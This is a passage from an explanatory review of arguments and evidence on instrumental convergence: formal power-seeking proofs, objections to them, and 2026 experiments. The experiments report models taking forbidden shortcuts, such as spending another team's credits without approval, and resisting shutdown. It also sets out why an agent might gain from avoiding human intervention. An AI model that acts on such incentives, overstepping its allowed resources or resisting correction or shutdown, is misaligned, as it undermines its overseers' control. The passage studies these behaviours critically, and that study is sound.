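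That result assumes the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so it doesn't cover an agent that only wants 32 paperclips on a desk by noon. The model also has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The swap works only if the larger side contains a copy of everything on the smaller one, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular random events can prevent this match. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but real AI systems are rarely optimal.

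Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the results to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, provided someone could redirect them towards different goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals an agent could have learned from its training. They argued that such an agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical too, so it doesn't show what any trained system does.

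Most agents may not choose the option that gives more power on average. Suppose one road is much better for 40 agents out of 100 and slightly worse for the other 60. It has the higher average value, but most of the agents should take the other road. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, for this kind of reason, seeking power is a detour for most goals.

### An agent with random desires

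Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Gallow makes three assumptions about them:

- No possible history of the world is likely to satisfy Sia more than any other.
- A history is as likely to be better than average for Sia, by any given amount, as it is to be worse by that amount.
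- Learning how much Sia would like some histories reveals nothing about how much it would like the others.

So Sia is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse. Given a plan that keeps Sia alive and one that doesn't, Sia is therefore no more likely to prefer the first than the second. Gallow reaches the same conclusion about plans to acquire resources, develop technology or become more intelligent.

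This result and the fork can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Taken one at a time, outcomes B, C and D each lose to A in half of the rankings, but A beats all three at once in only a quarter. Gallow's even odds apply to a comparison of two complete plans, whereas the three-in-four figure applies to a first step that leaves several plans open.

Gallow also found that Sia would tend to make choices that leave it more options later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. Nine of the ten prizes require waiting on the first day. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it has a 90% chance of waiting.

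However, the option that leaves more choices open can also be the one that risks death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia that settles on a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of the possible plans begin by playing. Unlike most people, Sia doesn't necessarily want to live, because its desires are random.

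Sia would also tend to choose actions that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes usually includes some that Sia likes and some it dislikes, so it is rarely the best option. An action whose result is certain is more often either the best option or the worst.

Finally, Sia would often avoid having its desires changed. For example, if a change would make it later choose coffee over tea, keeping its present desires lets it choose whichever it now prefers. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

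Gallow warns against treating these tendencies as predictions that Sia will do any particular thing. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### Objections to the random agent

Readers who commented on Gallow's draft objected that comparing complete plans misses the point. Sia might spend its first step improving its technology and use the improvement in every later step. Any one plan that begins this way might have only a 50% chance of being better than any one plan that doesn't. But most of the best plans could still begin this way, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

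Gallow replied that more plans might begin with the improvement, which favours it, but that those plans might also leave more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow didn't know which effect would be stronger. The commenter answered that both effects would disappear if every result were certain and the number of choices stayed the same, and that the improvement would still be valuable because each later action would do more.

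Whether the commenter is right depends on another of Gallow's assumptions, that how much Sia likes one history is unrelated to how much it likes similar ones. Suppose one control system can keep a greenhouse at 18, 19 or 20 degrees and another at 10, 21 or 30. If how much the agent likes each temperature is unrelated to how much it likes the others, the two systems are equally likely to offer its favourite. But if it wants the greenhouse as hot or as cold as possible, the system with the wider range is always better. Several readers thought agents would value similar situations similarly. If so, a wider range is valuable to more agents, though not to one that wants exactly 19 degrees.

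Another reader objected to the idea of a random goal. There are many ways to assign probabilities to goals, and the reader thought the only non-arbitrary one was to ask which goals actual training produces. This is a serious objection to using the fork or the proofs to predict what AI systems will do. They can show what to expect from an agent we know nothing about, but people who train an AI system know something about it.

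### When nobody can rank power

Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties with a model that assumes less. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, and its goals come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike. This process can produce any goal, but it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. The values it assigns to different outcomes can be related.

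Tarsney measures an agent's power by which lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A goal can be weakly, strictly or absolutely convergent. Suppose a random agent has two options, and one ranks higher for the goal. If the goal is weakly convergent, the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other. If it is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to choose it, and if it is absolutely convergent, the agent is certain to. Tarsney considers four definitions of power and proves how strongly convergent each one is.

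| One option gives more power than another if | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| It allows all the same lotteries and some new ones | More likely than the other |
| It allows small changes in every direction from each of the other's lotteries | Certain |
| It would allow all the same lotteries and some new ones if some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely as the other |
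| It would allow small changes in every direction if some outcomes swapped places | More likely than the other |

Money could meet the second definition if it raised the agent's chance of success at any goal. Tarsney grants that this idealises money a good deal, and that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

Survival seems to meet the first definition, because an agent that survives can either do nothing, which may have the same result as being dead, or do other things. Gallow gives survival only even odds, partly because Sia may care how a result comes about, in which case being alive and doing nothing isn't the same to it as being dead. The claim that almost any agent would want to survive therefore depends partly on whether the agent could mind being alive.

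It would be convenient to have one scale of power that could rank any two options, but Tarsney proves that no such scale can predict what random agents will choose. The proof works with any number of outcomes from three up. With four, the agent can have one of two abilities:

- It can *eliminate* any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each.
- It can *boost* any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

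An easy-to-please agent values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values only one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

| Agent | Value of eliminating | Value of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses to eliminate the one outcome it dislikes, and the other agent chooses to boost the one it likes. If a random process nearly always produces one kind of agent, nearly all the agents it produces will have that kind's preference. Any scale that ranks the abilities to eliminate and to boost outcomes, even as equal, will therefore be wrong about one of the two kinds.

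Absolute power would be worth 1 to both agents, because each could ensure an outcome it likes. But suppose each already has the ability it prefers and would end up with a value of 0 if it tried for absolute power and failed. By the rule for the charity's grant application, the hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is more than 50%. The easily pleased agent shouldn't take any risk, because it already has everything it wants.

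Tarsney's claim that near-absolute power would tempt most agents has exceptions, such as agents that can expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney adds that in a world with many strong rivals, like the present one, knowing that power is useful may be little help in predicting what agents will do.

One agent's power in this sense also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power tends to limit another's, but Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

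### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad accepts Turner and colleagues' proofs but denies that they support the claim about catastrophe. An agent that keeps its options open might use them for beneficial or harmless ends, such as saving the whales or drinking green tea. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. In the dissertation, Turner nevertheless predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs further assumptions about how the AI could gain from a takeover and what it could lose.

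In another objection, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state contains a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose outcome A at the fork is shutdown and is replaced with 100 such states. The agent's favourite outcome would then be on the left 100 times in 103, so the same argument would predict that most agents will go to Dreamland.

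If that prediction is right, people have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike. In that case, counting states is also not enough to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

A defender could reply that an agent that wants diamonds won't find any in Dreamland, however many outcomes are possible there. This is a good reason to expect that agent to stay out, but the argument now depends on what the agent wants rather than on how many outcomes are on each side.

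Thorstad's remaining objection is to the idea of swapping values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two actions would produce a version of Thorstad who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions would produce many more versions who prefer a crime. But listing more possible crimes doesn't make the real Thorstad more likely to commit one. People's values come from their genes and upbringing, and an AI system's come from its training, so neither set of values is assigned at random.

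Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar also partly answer the objection by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. Both answers shift the argument from counting goals to asking what training does.

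Clark offers a defence that does not depend on which goals are common. If people might override an agent's goal, the agent is less likely to achieve it, whatever that goal is. Suppose an agent completes its task 90% of the time when left alone, and people stop one run in ten at random. Its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so it would do better if people stopped it less often.

This argument assumes that an interruption never helps. If people stopped only the runs that were about to fail and corrected them, the agent would always succeed and should welcome the interruptions. Clark therefore limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and expect no benefit from being corrected. The argument also excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who could intervene. Even within those limits, Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction but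 not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

### Intuitions the proofs confirm and correct

These proofs give some support to the intuition that money or freedom is useful even before you know what it is for. An agent whose goals are unknown will probably take more options if it can get them without giving anything up. The proofs also support the intuition that near-absolute power would appeal to most agents, as long as they can get it without giving up much and aren't already satisfied.

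The proofs also correct some natural mistakes. An agent that keeps its options open won't necessarily stay alive, since Sia might play Russian roulette. It isn't always possible to say which of two agents has more power, because whether eliminating or boosting gives more depends on what the agent wants. And "most goals favour it" can be a weaker reason to act than it sounds, since it can be true when most versions of a goal make no difference.

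The proofs don't show whether people have these intuitions, whether the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones, how much risk a real system would accept, or whether it would mind taking resources from people. Watching what AI systems do is a more direct way to find out.

### What AI systems do when given ordinary tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven office-style computing tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing down an online service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's credits without the required approval. The researchers counted shortcuts that involved taking resources or resisting shutdown, and some similar ones that were less clearly examples of instrumental convergence.

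Models took such a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, taking the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. The overall average is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave on a particular task.

Some runs used versions of the tasks that changed one condition at a time. Models took the forbidden shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often when the official procedure couldn't succeed (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

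This fits Sharadin's point about comparisons. Taking another team's credits adds little to the chance of completing the task when the official procedure works, but it is the only way to complete the task when the procedure doesn't. Many models still failed the task rather than take the credits, so an instrumental reason to break the rule wasn't enough to make them do it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to know why models took the shortcuts. A model might have been pursuing a goal of its own, trying too hard to do what the user asked, or repeating a pattern from its training. These explanations can overlap, and they suggest different remedies.

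The dispute is clearest in tests of shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that the next request would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models did so in some situations. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

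Unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance to shutdown. A model told to answer a set of questions may carry on because its instructions seem to require it, rather than to preserve itself. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a later analysis of a shutdown experiment attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompt. They also describe a study by Hopman and colleagues in which models in realistic situations rarely schemed to protect themselves or acquire resources. Adding a few lines that encouraged the models to act more independently could considerably change how often they did so.

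Training can also make an agent pursue a resource without any plan for using it. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Like the students who worked longer for points, it pursued the means at the expense of the end. A theory of what helps an agent achieve its goals would not have predicted this.

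Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. In the last part, developers reward the model for answers that a computer can check, for example in mathematics. If rewarding success generally encouraged models to seek resources or avoid shutdown, one might expect such behaviour to increase throughout. The researchers gave the model the same 76 prompts at each stage, and another AI model judged whether its answers contained this kind of reasoning.

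| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early and then fell well below where it started. Between the first stage in the table and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three began to. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

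The exact rates are less certain, because a second AI judge often disagreed with the first. At step 200 they agreed on only 55% of the answers, barely more than the 50% expected if one of them had guessed at random. At the end of training they agreed on 88%, so the low final rate is more trustworthy than the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also measured what the model wrote, not what it did, and they note that such reasoning doesn't show that a model has a corresponding goal.

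Together, these experiments make it hard to believe that today's AI systems pursue resources whenever resources would help. They are weaker evidence about the claim that worries Bostrom, because the office tasks were short and had a definite end. Even a system with a strong tendency to accumulate resources would have had little use for a large amount of them. A better test would give a system an open-ended task and plenty of time.

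People predicting whether an agent will pursue a resource should count possible goals only if they know nothing about its actual goals. Once they have any evidence about how it was trained or how it has behaved, they should use that instead.

Suppose the office that uses an AI system to book rooms wants to know whether the system would overspend. The staff could test it with imaginary money before giving it a real account. The budget would be large enough in some trials and too small for any suitable room in others. In every trial, the staff should state clearly that the system may not use other departments' money. If it breaks this rule only when it can't otherwise succeed, the staff should give it an easy way to report that the budget is too small, then test it again. If it takes extra money even when it has no use for more, a bigger budget won't solve the problem.
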